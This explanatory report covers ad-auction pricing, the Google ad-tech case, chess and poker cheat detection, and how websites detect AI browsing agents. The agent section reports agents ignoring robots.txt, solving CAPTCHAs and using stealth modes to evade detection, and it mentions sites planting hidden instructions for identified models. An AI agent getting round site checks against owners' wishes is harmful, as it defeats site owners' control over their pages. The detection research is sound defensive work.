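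The usual response is to charge the skilled bidder more. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price (the least the seller will accept), whichever is greater. If one advertiser bids $10 and the next bids $4, the winner pays $4 and keeps $6 of value. A reserve of $8 would bring in twice as much, but applying it to everyone would leave the space unsold whenever the first advertiser stayed away. A personalised reserve avoids this by requiring $8 from the first advertiser and perhaps $3 from the second. The effect is similar to that of Betfair's extra fee on big winners.

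Exchanges and buying platforms also limit how many bid requests each platform receives. If an exchange has a million requests a second and a platform receives 50,000, the platform sees only 5% of them. They do this mainly to save computing power, and an exchange can save more by sending fewer requests to platforms that rarely buy. But a skilled bidder that waits for a few underpriced views also buys rarely, so the exchange can mistake it for a customer that isn't worth serving.

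Between about 2017 and 2019, most of the industry moved to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. In a single second-price auction with a fixed reserve, an advertiser does best by bidding exactly what a view is worth to it. But a dishonest exchange could see a $10 bid and then set the reserve at $9.99, and the bidder could not tell this from a close rival bid. First-price auctions prevent this trick, but an advertiser must then bid below its true value to make any profit, so it needs a program that predicts how low it can bid and still win.

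### Bidding low to keep the price down

A seller that sets reserve prices based on past bids gives buyers a reason to hide what they are willing to pay. Suppose a buyer values each lot of a thousand views at $10 and is the only bidder in two successive second-price auctions. The reserve in the first auction is $6. If the buyer wins, the seller raises the reserve to $9 for the second. If the buyer bids below $6, the seller cuts it to $3.

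| What happens | First auction | Second auction | Buyer's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer bids $10 both times | Pays $6 | Pays $9 | $5 | $15 |
| Buyer bids low, then $10 | Buys nothing | Pays $3 | $7 | $3 |
| Seller keeps the reserve at $6 | Pays $6 | Pays $6 | $8 | $12 |

Bidding low costs the buyer $4 in the first auction but gains it $6 in the second. The seller ends up with $3 by trying to learn from the bids, when it could have earned $12 by promising to ignore them. The buyer would also prefer that promise, but only if it believed the seller.

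Whether bidding low is better depends on how patient the buyer is. If the buyer values a dollar of gain in the second auction at a fraction γ of a dollar now, honest bidding is worth 4 + γ and bidding low is worth 7γ, so bidding low is better only if γ is above two-thirds. Someone advertising a concert on Friday has little use for cheap views on Saturday and should bid honestly. Competition also helps the seller. If a rival always bids $5, a buyer who bids low in the first auction pays $5 in the second, for a total gain of $5, the same as from honest bidding.

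Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied this problem over many rounds in which a seller names a price and a buyer accepts or refuses. They measured the seller's regret, the revenue it loses compared with selling to a buyer that accepts any price below its value. If the buyer cares more about the present than the far future, the seller can set prices so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the buyer is perfectly patient, the seller's total regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds under any pricing method.

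One method starts with a high price, lowers it each time the buyer refuses, and fixes it once the buyer accepts. Buying therefore can't lead to a higher price later. The buyer can still hold out for a lower price, but it gives up ad views while it waits.

This limits a seller's ability to charge for skill. Personalised reserves should work best on small advertisers with short campaigns, and worst on large, patient buying platforms that take part in billions of auctions. It is also an exception to the rule that signals based on results are costly to disguise, since a bidder can recover the loss from a poor result in one auction in the next.

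The seller may also try to exploit the buyer's learning. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) develops bidding algorithms intended to remain safe even when the auctioneer changes the auction from round to round.

### When the auctioneer uses the bids

Google runs a leading advertising exchange, an ad server that many publishers use to choose which ad to show, and tools that advertisers use to bid. In April 2025, in *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and publisher ad servers and had unlawfully tied its exchange and ad server together.

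One of the practices in the case, Last Look, let Google's exchange see the best bid from rival exchanges before completing its own auction. Suppose a rival offers $4.00 and an advertiser on Google's exchange would pay up to $5.00. Without seeing the rival's bid, the advertiser might offer $4.60 to be reasonably sure of winning. With Last Look, Google's exchange could win at $4.01, and the publisher would receive 59 cents less.

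The rival also faces adverse selection. Google's bidders have the chance to beat its price, so it wins a view only when none of them thinks the view is worth more. It therefore has to bid less for everything, even if it is as good at valuing views as Google's customers are.

Google ended Last Look in 2019, when it moved to first-price auctions, but it also introduced Unified Pricing Rules. These stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google's exchange than for others, a form of personalised reserve they had often used. In a separate lawsuit, Texas and other states accused Google of using advertisers' past bids to set personalised reserves on its own exchange.

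Google's proposed remedies (2025) would again let publishers set different minimum prices for different bidders, and would ban Google from rebuilding Last Look. Google later offered rival routes into its auctions the same speed and data, PPC Land reports. The government wanted Google to sell the exchange. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that on September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema ordered changes to the system but refused to break up the business.

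The six-year order requires Google to share real-time auction data with competitors, according to Montoya (2026) in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business*. Montoya doubts it will be enough, citing the government's evidence that Google replaced abandoned practices with new ones that also favoured it. The judge considered a break-up too complex and thought rules on conduct could achieve the same result. The order's success will depend heavily on the monitor and technical committee that oversee it, because a bidder that sees only its own bids and results can't check how the exchange used them.

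## How do websites detect AI agents, and how well does it work?

A website can observe a visitor's connection, browser and clicks, while an advertising exchange has to judge the visitor from a short bid request. Websites need this extra evidence because AI browsing agents are harder to detect than older bots. Most of these agents use an ordinary browser for ordinary tasks, such as booking a flight.

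Websites check for agents in several stages, roughly in the order that evidence becomes available. The early checks use little computing power and take a fraction of a second. Later checks tend to reveal more, but they take longer, and some also inconvenience human visitors.

### Names, addresses and connections

The simplest measure is a file called robots.txt, where a site's owner lists pages that bots should not open. Compliance is voluntary. The owner can also block any visitor whose software sends the name of a known bot, but a program can send a false name.

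Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested both measures in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. They set up nine websites with different defences and a tenth with none, and sent 12 programs to them in early 2026. Three were scrapers, which download pages without opening a browser, three were tools that run a browser from a fixed script, and six were AI agents. Neither robots.txt nor the name filter stopped any of the agents. They stopped only Scrapy, a scraper that obeys robots.txt by default.

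Every visitor also has an IP address, which tells the site where to send its reply. Reputation services record which addresses belong to data centres and which have a history of abuse. These records help sites detect some cloud agents, which run on a company's servers. About 88% of the addresses that ChatGPT Agent used belonged to data centres, compared with only 1% for Skyvern, another cloud agent, because Skyvern's visits came through home connections. A local agent runs on the user's computer, so it has the same address as the user.

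Before a secure page loads, the browser and the site use a protocol called TLS to agree on how to encrypt the connection. The browser first sends a list of the encryption methods and options it supports. The list depends on the software, so the site can condense it into a short code, called a connection fingerprint, and compare it with the fingerprints of known programs. If a scraper identifies itself as Chrome but its list differs from Chrome's, the site can detect the mismatch. An agent that runs in a real copy of Chrome produces no mismatch, and Fayolle and colleagues found that local agents often had the same connection fingerprints as browsers used by people.

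To measure how much each layer reveals, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. It had to work out whether a visit came from a person or from a particular tool. The usual measure of success is the F1 score. Suppose a classifier attributes 100 visits to ChatGPT Agent and is right about 80 of them, but ChatGPT Agent actually made 160 visits. Its precision is 80/100, or 0.8, and its recall is 80/160, or 0.5. The F1 score is

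2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.62

Fayolle and colleagues' classifier scored 0.54 using addresses, 0.42 using connection fingerprints and 0.79 using both. These scores are averages across all types of visitor, and a score of 1 means no mistakes.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a better score of 0.74 from connection data, in a test with six agents, 30 people and three traditional crawlers. But the classifier never identified Gemini correctly from these data, because Gemini's connections were almost identical to those of Claude and ChatGPT.

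### What the browser reveals

A browser fingerprint is the set of technical attributes a browser reveals, such as screen size, fonts and the number of processor cores. A site collects most of these by running a small program on the page.

Some agents stand out because they run on unusual machines. In Fayolle and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) independently found the same two values. Others stand out because their attributes are inconsistent. In Kang and colleagues' test, 89% of Browser Use's requests contained a combination of labels that no normal browser would send.

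Several agents offer a "stealth" mode meant to help them avoid detection, but it often made them easier to detect. Browser Use and Crawl4AI both passed one of Google's bot checks in their normal modes and failed it in stealth mode. Disguising some of an agent's attributes can make them inconsistent with the rest.

Fayolle and colleagues got an F1 score of 0.93 from browser attributes alone and 0.99 from all the layers together. Wang and colleagues got only 0.82 from browser attributes. Much of the difference comes from three agents, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, which had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. None of them shared a fingerprint with a person, so a site that only needed to tell agents from people would have done better than 0.82.

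That separation may be partly due to how the experiment was set up. The people in Wang and colleagues' study used their own computers, while the local agents ran on three laboratory machines. The classifier could therefore have succeeded by recognising the machines, and an agent on a participant's own laptop might have been much harder to detect. Fayolle and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same two computers for people and local agents, but they recorded only 40 human visits, all of which they made themselves.

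### Puzzles and calculations

A CAPTCHA is a test designed to be easy for people and hard for programs. Early versions showed distorted letters. Some newer ones, such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3, score visitors on their browser and behaviour instead of setting a puzzle.

Proof-of-work requires the visitor's computer to solve a calculation before a page opens. It doesn't test whether the visitor is a person. If each page requires a one-second calculation, a scraper needs more than 11 days of computing time to copy a million pages. An agent that opens ten pages to book a flight needs only ten seconds, the same as a person. Proof-of-work can therefore discourage bulk copying, but it has little effect on an agent doing a small task for one user.

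The table shows how many programs got past each of Fayolle and colleagues' defences. An agent counts as successful if at least one version of it got through.

| Defence | Scrapers (of 3) | Scripted browsers (of 3) | AI agents (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Filter on declared names | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA that can set a challenge | 0 | 0 | 3 |
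| Anubis, a proof-of-work system | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to a CAPTCHA | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Prosopo and Anubis | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's blocking | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Prosopo and Turnstile stopped every scripted browser, because a fixed script can't deal with a challenge its author didn't anticipate. But AI agents can read the page and work out what to do. Two of them, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, passed all nine defences when they used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model.

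Cloudflare, which about 23% of websites use, did worst in this comparison. Its free blocking let even simple scrapers through. However, it acted only on traffic from known data centres, and the test traffic came from a university, so the same scrapers might have been blocked if they had run on a rented server in a data centre.

Some of the agents' failures were refusals. Claude for Chrome declined to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA on 20 occasions, citing safety guidelines against bypassing such tests, and the study counted these attempts as blocked. The CAPTCHA worked in those cases because the agent was willing to treat it as a notice to keep out. Other agents kept trying, and Skyvern sometimes reloaded the page repeatedly.

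CAPTCHAs differ greatly in difficulty. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that two general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, solved 57% and 60% of a varied set, while a model trained specifically for the task solved 84%. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) introduced puzzles that stopped every agent tested. People solved them at the first attempt 98.8% of the time, so about one person in 80 would initially be turned away. Developers have released more capable models since these studies appeared in February and March 2026, so people's advantage may already be smaller.

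### Typing, scrolling and pointing

A behavioural fingerprint is the pattern of typing, scrolling, pointing and timing that identifies a type of visitor. Wang and colleagues compared these patterns in people and seven agents: Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Manus, Browser Use, Skyvern and Comet, the browser over which Amazon sued Perplexity.

Each agent made 1,000 visits to a test website, divided among three tasks: booking a flight, putting three cheap keyboards in a shopping cart, and posting a summary of a forum discussion. Fifty-six students did the same tasks in 546 recorded sessions. The researchers collected 50 behavioural features and 418 browser features from each session.

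The typing patterns were very different:

| Visitor | How it entered text | Average gap between keys | Average time a key was held |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly key by key | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | Up to 20 characters by key, the rest at once | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Browser Use | Key by key | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Manus | Key by key | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled the field directly, but typed when told to | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
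| Atlas, ChatGPT Agent and Comet | Pasted the text | None | Not comparable |

At these average speeds, a person takes more than four seconds to type a 20-letter name, while Browser Use takes about a third of a second. The gap between a person's keystrokes also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 79 ms, compared with less than 1 ms for each agent that typed. People also often press the next key before releasing the last one.

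The agents scrolled in jumps. Some, such as Skyvern and Manus, went straight to an item and often stopped at exactly the same place on every visit, probably because they located the item in the page's code. Others moved down the page in short bursts, as if examining one screenful at a time. People scrolled more continuously and usually for longer, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled further than people on average.

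When an agent clicked a button, its pointer appeared there without crossing the space in between, whereas a person's pointer left a continuous, curved path. But Kang and colleagues recorded pointer movement between clicks for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Whether an agent's pointer moves between clicks may therefore depend on the software the model uses to control the browser.

Wang and colleagues' classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.999 using behavioural features alone, and made no mistakes when it also used browser features. Kang and colleagues also report 100% accuracy from behaviour.

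These scores come from complete sessions, but a site that wants to stop an agent before it buys something has less data. Wang and colleagues' behavioural classifier needed about three minutes to approach its best score, and most of the agents had finished their tasks by then. Adding browser features cut that time to about one minute. Kang and colleagues' combined classifier had an F1 score of just over 0.6 after a visitor's first three requests.

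The behavioural classifier also did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. A classifier trained only on shopping and forum visits has no examples of how an agent uses a date picker. In some cases the classifier may have mistaken one agent for another, which would matter less to a site that only needs to tell agents from people.

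Adding browser features raised the score on unfamiliar tasks back to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the agents used the same machines for all three tasks, so the classifier may again have been recognising the laboratory computers. Kang and colleagues tested for a similar problem because all 30 of their human participants had used one laptop. When they removed features that might identify the machine, the F1 score for recognising people from connection data fell from 0.97 to 0.84, although behavioural features still identified everyone.

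Kang and colleagues' perfect score is nevertheless hard to apply to an ordinary website, because they designed their pages to expose differences between agents. A hotel's booking page, for example, is unlikely to reveal those differences as clearly. One of the test pages had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and only two of the six agents clicked it. The other four skipped the last page, which responded to a click after a delay, in all 30 of their runs.

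### Why Cloudflare found one agent in seven

Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free AI bot controls on their test site and sent the seven agents to it. Only Manus failed to complete the tasks. It is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but Claude for Chrome and Comet were running on local computers and kept working.

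Comparing Cloudflare with Wang and colleagues' own classifier, which found all seven agents, is somewhat unfair. They had trained the classifier on thousands of visits by the same agents to the same site. Cloudflare has to deal with unfamiliar agents on millions of different sites, and its customers will complain if it blocks human visitors. The test also covered only Cloudflare's free service. Still, a site owner who switched on the "Block AI Bots" control would have let most of these agents in.

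According to Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026), all customers have been able to set separate rules for search, agent and training bots since July. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced further controls for personal agents in November. The tests by Wang and colleagues and by Fayolle and colleagues came before both changes, so they don't show how well the new tools work.

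Separate rules help only if the site can tell which visitors are agents. An agent can prove its identity by signing its requests, but signing is voluntary. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) points out that sites rely on behavioural detection when agents don't sign, and that this still sorts visitors only into humans and bots. A site that allows shopping agents but not ticket-buying bots needs to tell the two apart. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how an agent also hides who the user is, because it stands between the user and the site.

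### Which model is behind the agent?

Some sites may want to know which language model is controlling an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 14 models from their clicks, scrolls, key presses and pauses. The models answered questions using Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon.

The classifier's average F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the task, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. The easiest model to recognise, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, scored about 0.96. The length and regularity of a model's pauses were the most useful clues. Random delays made the classifier less accurate until the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions.

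Identification required a fairly long visit. The average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events, such as clicks and key presses, and 0.72 after 100.

Among these 14 models, skill at a task had almost no bearing on how easy a model was to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of one set of questions correctly and was identified on that task with an F1 score of 0.69. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model, answered 3% correctly and was identified with a score of 0.90.

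The method failed when the agents used different software to turn the model's decisions into browser actions. The researchers trained a classifier on six models using one program, Midscene.js, and tested it on the same models using another, Browser Use. They also did the reverse. F1 scores fell from around 0.8 to between 0.10 and 0.21, compared with about 0.17 for guessing. Training on both programs restored the scores to between 0.74 and 0.81.

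This result helps explain what Wang and colleagues' classifier had learned. Each of their seven agents had its own software, and some typing patterns came directly from that software's settings. For example, the researchers found the same 10 ms delay between keys in Skyvern's published code that they had measured on the page. A classifier that relies on such details recognises a particular version of a product and may need new examples whenever the developer changes the code.

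Lugoloobi and colleagues' method also worked poorly on websites it wasn't trained on. Training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon, or the reverse, gave scores of 0.26 to 0.30. A site that wants to identify models would therefore have to collect examples on its own pages. Once the researchers had the data, they could retrain their classifier in about three seconds.

New models are harder to identify because a normal classifier must choose from the types it knows, so it mislabels any unfamiliar visitor. The researchers therefore left one model at a time out of training and tested whether the classifier could recognise it as unknown. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen visit from the unknown model looked less familiar than one from a known model, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Most models scored above 0.6, and the highest score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on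 one of the Wikipedia tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest to identify when the classifier had examples of it, scored below 0.5 on three of the four tasks.

Wang and colleagues' classifier has the same limitation, since it wasn't designed to recognise new agents as a separate type. They suggest that the broad differences between agents and people may also hold for agents they didn't test. This is plausible for agents that paste text or type at 1 ms intervals, but they didn't measure it.

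Lugoloobi and colleagues present model identification mainly as a risk to users. A site that has identified the model could choose hidden instructions known to work on it, or give it false information that other visitors don't see. Their experiment included no people and assumed the site had already identified the visitor as an agent, so it provides no false positive rate.

### How much a perfect score proves

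Even Wang and colleagues' perfect score is weak evidence about false positives. They held back a fifth of their data for testing, which would have included only about 109 human sessions. A detector that wrongly flags 2.7% of human sessions would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 109 (0.973¹⁰⁹ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a false positive rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level. For Kang and colleagues' 30 participants, the corresponding figure is 9.5%.

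This uncertainty matters because agents make up only about 2% of traffic, by HUMAN Security's estimate. At that share, a site with 10,000 visitors would have 200 agents. A detector that caught all of them but had a false positive rate of 2.7% would also flag about 265 people, who would make up 57% of the flagged visitors. The true false positive rate may be far lower, but these experiments are too small to establish that. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 human sessions with no false positives.

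Behavioural detection would be easier if agents made up a larger share of visitors. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to its customers' sites is automated and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. But that total includes crawlers and other simple bots, many of which a site can remove by checking names, addresses and connections. Agents may be a small minority of the visitors left for a behavioural detector to classify.

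The calculation also holds only if the people in the test resemble the site's visitors. Wang and colleagues' participants were all undergraduates at one university, and none of the studies describes recruiting people who use the web in unusual ways. The most informative feature in Wang and colleagues' combined classifier was whether the visitor had pasted any text, but people also paste text, and password managers can fill in a form without any key presses. Someone who dictates text or controls the pointer with assistive software might also lack the typing rhythm and curved mouse movements that the classifier associates with people. A detector that mistook such a person for an agent could do so on every visit.

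## How do chess and poker sites catch players who use machines?

Chess sites can record clicks and pauses as other websites do, but they can also judge the moves. Chess programs, called engines, are much stronger than any person, so a site can use one to grade every move of a finished game. A typical cheat is a person who copies an engine's moves from another window or a phone, so the machine's contribution shows mainly in the choice of moves, as in the football betting case.

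### How often should a player agree with the engine?

Good chess players often choose the same move as an engine without help, so a high rate of agreement means little without an expected rate to compare it with. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, designed the method that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses.

In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (2025), Regan gives the expected rates at which players choose the same move as the engine Stockfish. The rate is about 50% for a strong amateur rated 2100. It rises only from 39% for a club player rated 1400 to 61% for the world's best players, who are rated around 2800.

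The method has two stages. A screening test compares how often each player agrees with a chess engine to the average for that rating. It can cover a whole tournament within an hour of the games finishing, but it only shows who deserves a closer look. The full test takes hours of computing per game. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) describes how this test uses the player's rating to set three parameters, for strategic judgement, consistency in tactical positions and depth of thinking. It then uses them to calculate a probability for every legal move in every position the player faced.

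Let *p* be the probability that the player picks the engine's move in a given position. Adding up *p* over all the positions gives the expected number of agreements, *E*. If the player actually agreed *K* times, then

*z* = (*K* − *E*) / √(sum of *p*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a player rated 2100 makes 250 moves in a nine-game tournament and picks the engine's move 160 times. If the probability of a match is 0.5 on every move, the expected number of matches is 125 and the standard deviation is √(250 × 0.25), or about 7.9, so *z* is (160 − 125)/7.9 = 4.4. Moves in the same game are not fully independent, so Regan lowers *z* by 10–15%, to about 3.9 here.

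The full test can reverse that impression if the positions were unusually easy. Suppose a fifth of positions normally have an obvious best move, which everyone finds, and the player matches the engine on 37.5% of the rest, giving the usual 50% overall. If two-fifths of this player's positions had an obvious best move, *E* would be about 156, and 160 agreements would be unremarkable. Regan says this kind of finding is the most common outcome of a full test.

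### Why the threshold must be strict

FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 individual tournament results a year, so some honest players will get remarkable scores by luck. In 2023 Regan's screening gave a player rated in the 1400s a score five standard deviations above normal, though the player had won only 4 points out of 9.

| Threshold | Chance that an honest player reaches it | Honest players flagged per 100,000 |
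|---|---|---|
| *z* = 2 | 1 in 44 | 2,275 |
| *z* = 3 | 1 in 741 | 135 |
| *z* = 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 3 |
| *z* = 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 |

As with AI agents on websites, the rarer cheats are, the larger the share of flags that fall on honest people. Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, compared with 1 or 2 in 100 online. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 100,000 in-person results would include 10 cheats. If all 10 passed a threshold of 4, about 3 honest players would pass it too, making up about a quarter of those flagged. In 100,000 online results, at a rate of 2%, the same threshold would flag 2,000 cheats and about 3 honest players.

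Regan therefore wants a *z* of about 5 before anyone convicts an in-person player on statistics alone, but would accept 2.5 as support for other evidence, such as a phone in the player's pocket. The calculation optimistically assumes that every cheat passes the threshold. If only one in ten did, three of the four in-person players flagged would be honest.

Online sites can combine evidence from a player's moves with interface data, such as clicks and switches between windows. If each gives a *z* of 3.5 and the two are independent, the combined score is (3.5 + 3.5)/√2, or 4.95. An honest player would score that high by chance about once in 2.7 million tests.

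*Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in this approach. Some kinds of engine use leave the total number of agreements with the engine unchanged, and officials who retest a player after every round will raise more false alarms than the threshold suggests. The paper's alternative also uses the order of a player's moves and corrects for repeated testing. In tests on simulated players, it caught 98% of blatant cheats but hardly any subtle ones.

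### What Chess.com's figures show

Chess.com, the largest chess site, closed 148,623 accounts for fair play violations in June 2026, according to its monthly update *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). Eighteen belonged to titled players, such as international masters. The site closed 163,856 accounts in May. In January it closed 152,000, or 0.52% of active users, according to *Fair Play Update* (2026).

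Chess.com says in *Titled Review Process Explained* that 90% of account closures are automatic, while titled players get a separate review. The consultancy Oxera notes in *Computer move?* that the big chess sites have not published the details of their detection systems. Outsiders can therefore infer little from the number of closures about the false positive rate or how many cheats the site misses.

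Chess.com's *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* examines the site's weekly event for titled players. It reports that 674 players did better than expected at least once in a year, and that the site eventually closed the accounts of 3.6% of them for cheating in the event. The site closed the accounts of 0.7% of the 3,666 players who never did better than expected.

Players with unexpectedly good results were about five times as likely to have their accounts closed. But the percentages work out to roughly 24 closures among these players and 26 among the others. About half of the players caught had therefore never stood out by their results, and a site that investigated only surprising results would have missed them.

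Since September 2025, Chess.com has required players in its prize events to run monitoring software called Proctor. Its *Fair Play Update* (2025) reports far fewer cases of cheating in those events since then. Proctor may be deterring cheats, but detected cases could also have fallen because the remaining cheating is harder to find.

### Two disputes over evidence

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann in St. Louis and withdrew from the tournament. Niemann admitted cheating in some online games when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person. Chess.com then published a report alleging that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some for prize money, according to Front Office Sports' *Report Alleges Chess Grandmaster Cheated in Over 100 Games*.

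Regan examined Niemann's recent play for the St. Louis organisers and found it within the expected range for his rating, but Time reports that Regan largely endorsed Chess.com's report. The two positions are compatible because they concern different games and Chess.com had interface data that an in-person tournament doesn't produce. A normal *z* score also doesn't rule out cheating, since help that is small or rare enough won't stand out.

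The second dispute was about who may publish such statistics. From 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, posted lists of players whose online results he considered suspicious. He relied mainly on winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. He targeted the grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura, David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky, among others. Naroditsky died in October 2025.

Long winning streaks look more suspicious than they are. If a player wins 90% of games against weaker opponents, the chance of winning a particular 40 in a row is only about 1.5%. But someone who plays 10,000 such games should have about 15 streaks of at least 40 wins. An investigator who picks out each player's best run and calculates its probability as if those games had been chosen in advance will therefore mistake many honest players for cheats.

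FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) reports that David Smerdon, a grandmaster and academic, checked Kramnik's claims by applying Kramnik's own settings to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com. He found their streaks consistent with chance. Regan, who also checked the claims, found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games.

In July 2026 FIDE's ethics panel banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended. All three members found him guilty of cyberbullying, and a majority found that he had made reckless accusations using a method nobody had validated. The chairman dissented from the finding on reckless accusations, arguing that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation and that FIDE's experts had not refuted the method.

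The panel also observed that nobody who runs an established detection system publishes data about named players. Navara had reported panic attacks after Kramnik's posts, which suggests how much a public false positive can harm a player. Kramnik appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport set a hearing for December 4, 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026).

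### Engines that play like people

Regan's method works because engines and people choose different moves. Researchers at the University of Toronto have spent several years building programs that choose moves as people do. Their Maia models learn from games on the website Lichess and predict which moves a player of a given rating will make, including mistakes.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest version of Maia, Maia-3, predicted 57.1% of the moves in a test set of 884,049 positions, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 52.0% for Maia-2. No model could reach 100%, because two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position.

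A program that imitates 2100-rated players should agree with Stockfish about half the time, as those players do. That rate would stand out on an account rated 1400, with a *z* of about 3.6 after 250 moves, but it wouldn't distinguish the program from a human on an account rated 2100. Because the program also copies human mistakes, it loses most of an engine's advantage and can't win much more than the people it imitates.

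Sites can use the same models to detect engine use. Playing a move that Maia-3 gives a 60% chance of being played is not unusual. But if a player keeps choosing the engine's move when Maia-3 gives it a 1% chance, evidence of engine use builds up quickly.

### Recognising a player by style

Researchers can also identify individual players from their moves. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that, given 100 games by one player, picked that player from thousands of candidates 98% of the time.

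Identifying players from their moves becomes much less accurate with less evidence. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) trained a separate model for each of 400 players and attributed games to the player whose model predicted the moves best. This method was right 98.3% of the time with 100 complete games, but 11% with ten games and no opening moves (the first 15 by each side). Random guessing would be right 0.25% of the time.

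A site could use this to notice a banned player who returns under a new name, or an account that someone else has started to use. The 2020 study found that its models predicted outsiders' games poorly, so low scores from every model can show that none of the known players made the moves. But a nine-game tournament is probably too short for a reliable answer. The technique would also identify people who play anonymously for legitimate reasons.

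Copying one person's style seems harder than recognising it. According to *Matilda* (2026), earlier methods needed at least 5,000 games by a player to build a useful personal model, although a newer one, Maia4All, needs only about 20. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) found that tuning Maia-2 to individuals improved its average accuracy by just 0.5%. The study treats this partly as a sign that move accuracy measures style poorly, so an imitation might be more convincing than one would expect from that figure.

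### Why poker is harder

A poker player acts without seeing the opponents' cards, and good play includes some deliberate randomness. With the same hand in the same situation, the best strategy may be to bet 70% of the time and check (decline to bet) 30% of the time. A site can see every card afterwards, but it can't grade a single bet as right or wrong. It has to compare how often the player bets and checks with the ideal frequencies over many similar hands. Serious players also study with programs that calculate those frequencies, so a close match doesn't prove that a machine is playing.

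Luck makes profit an even slower way to detect a program. Suppose a program wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet), with a standard deviation of 90. By the formula used earlier for bettors, its profit would reach *z* = 3 after (3 × 90/5)² = 2,916 blocks of 100 hands, or about 290,000 hands. That would take nearly 1,000 hours at 300 hands an hour across several tables, and it would show only that the account belongs to a winning player, who could be human.

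Poker sites therefore have more reason to look for links between accounts and for inhuman playing hours or timing. Someone who runs one program on a hundred accounts makes more money than with one account, but also leaves a hundred similar records for the site to compare.

Most publicly known enforcement has followed accusations. In January 2026 the professional poker player Martin Zamani exposed a bot operation on social media. According to European Business Magazine, a poker site banned 98 linked accounts within hours and paid $156,446 to affected players. The speed of the bans suggests that the site could recognise the accounts once someone had pointed them out.

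Accusers can also be wrong. Pokerrrr reports that when players accused the poker site Americas Cardroom of harbouring bots, its chief executive said it had already reviewed all 368 players named and cleared more than half. A representative of WPT Global, another site, confirmed that it had banned bots after a customer complained and said refunds typically took at least three months. Poker Academy reports that the customer received a reward of about $3.85 per bot and no compensation for the money lost. None of these sites gave the share of hands that bots play.

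*The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, is the most detailed account of an organised operation. It describes a group of mathematically talented students in Siberia who developed poker software and formed what became known as Bot Farm Corporation. They began as players, borrowing money from their parents and staking friends for a share of the winnings, according to an extract on Longreads (2024). Such an operation can spread its play over many accounts, so a site that judges each account separately may never see enough hands from any one of them to act.

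### Separate competitions for machines

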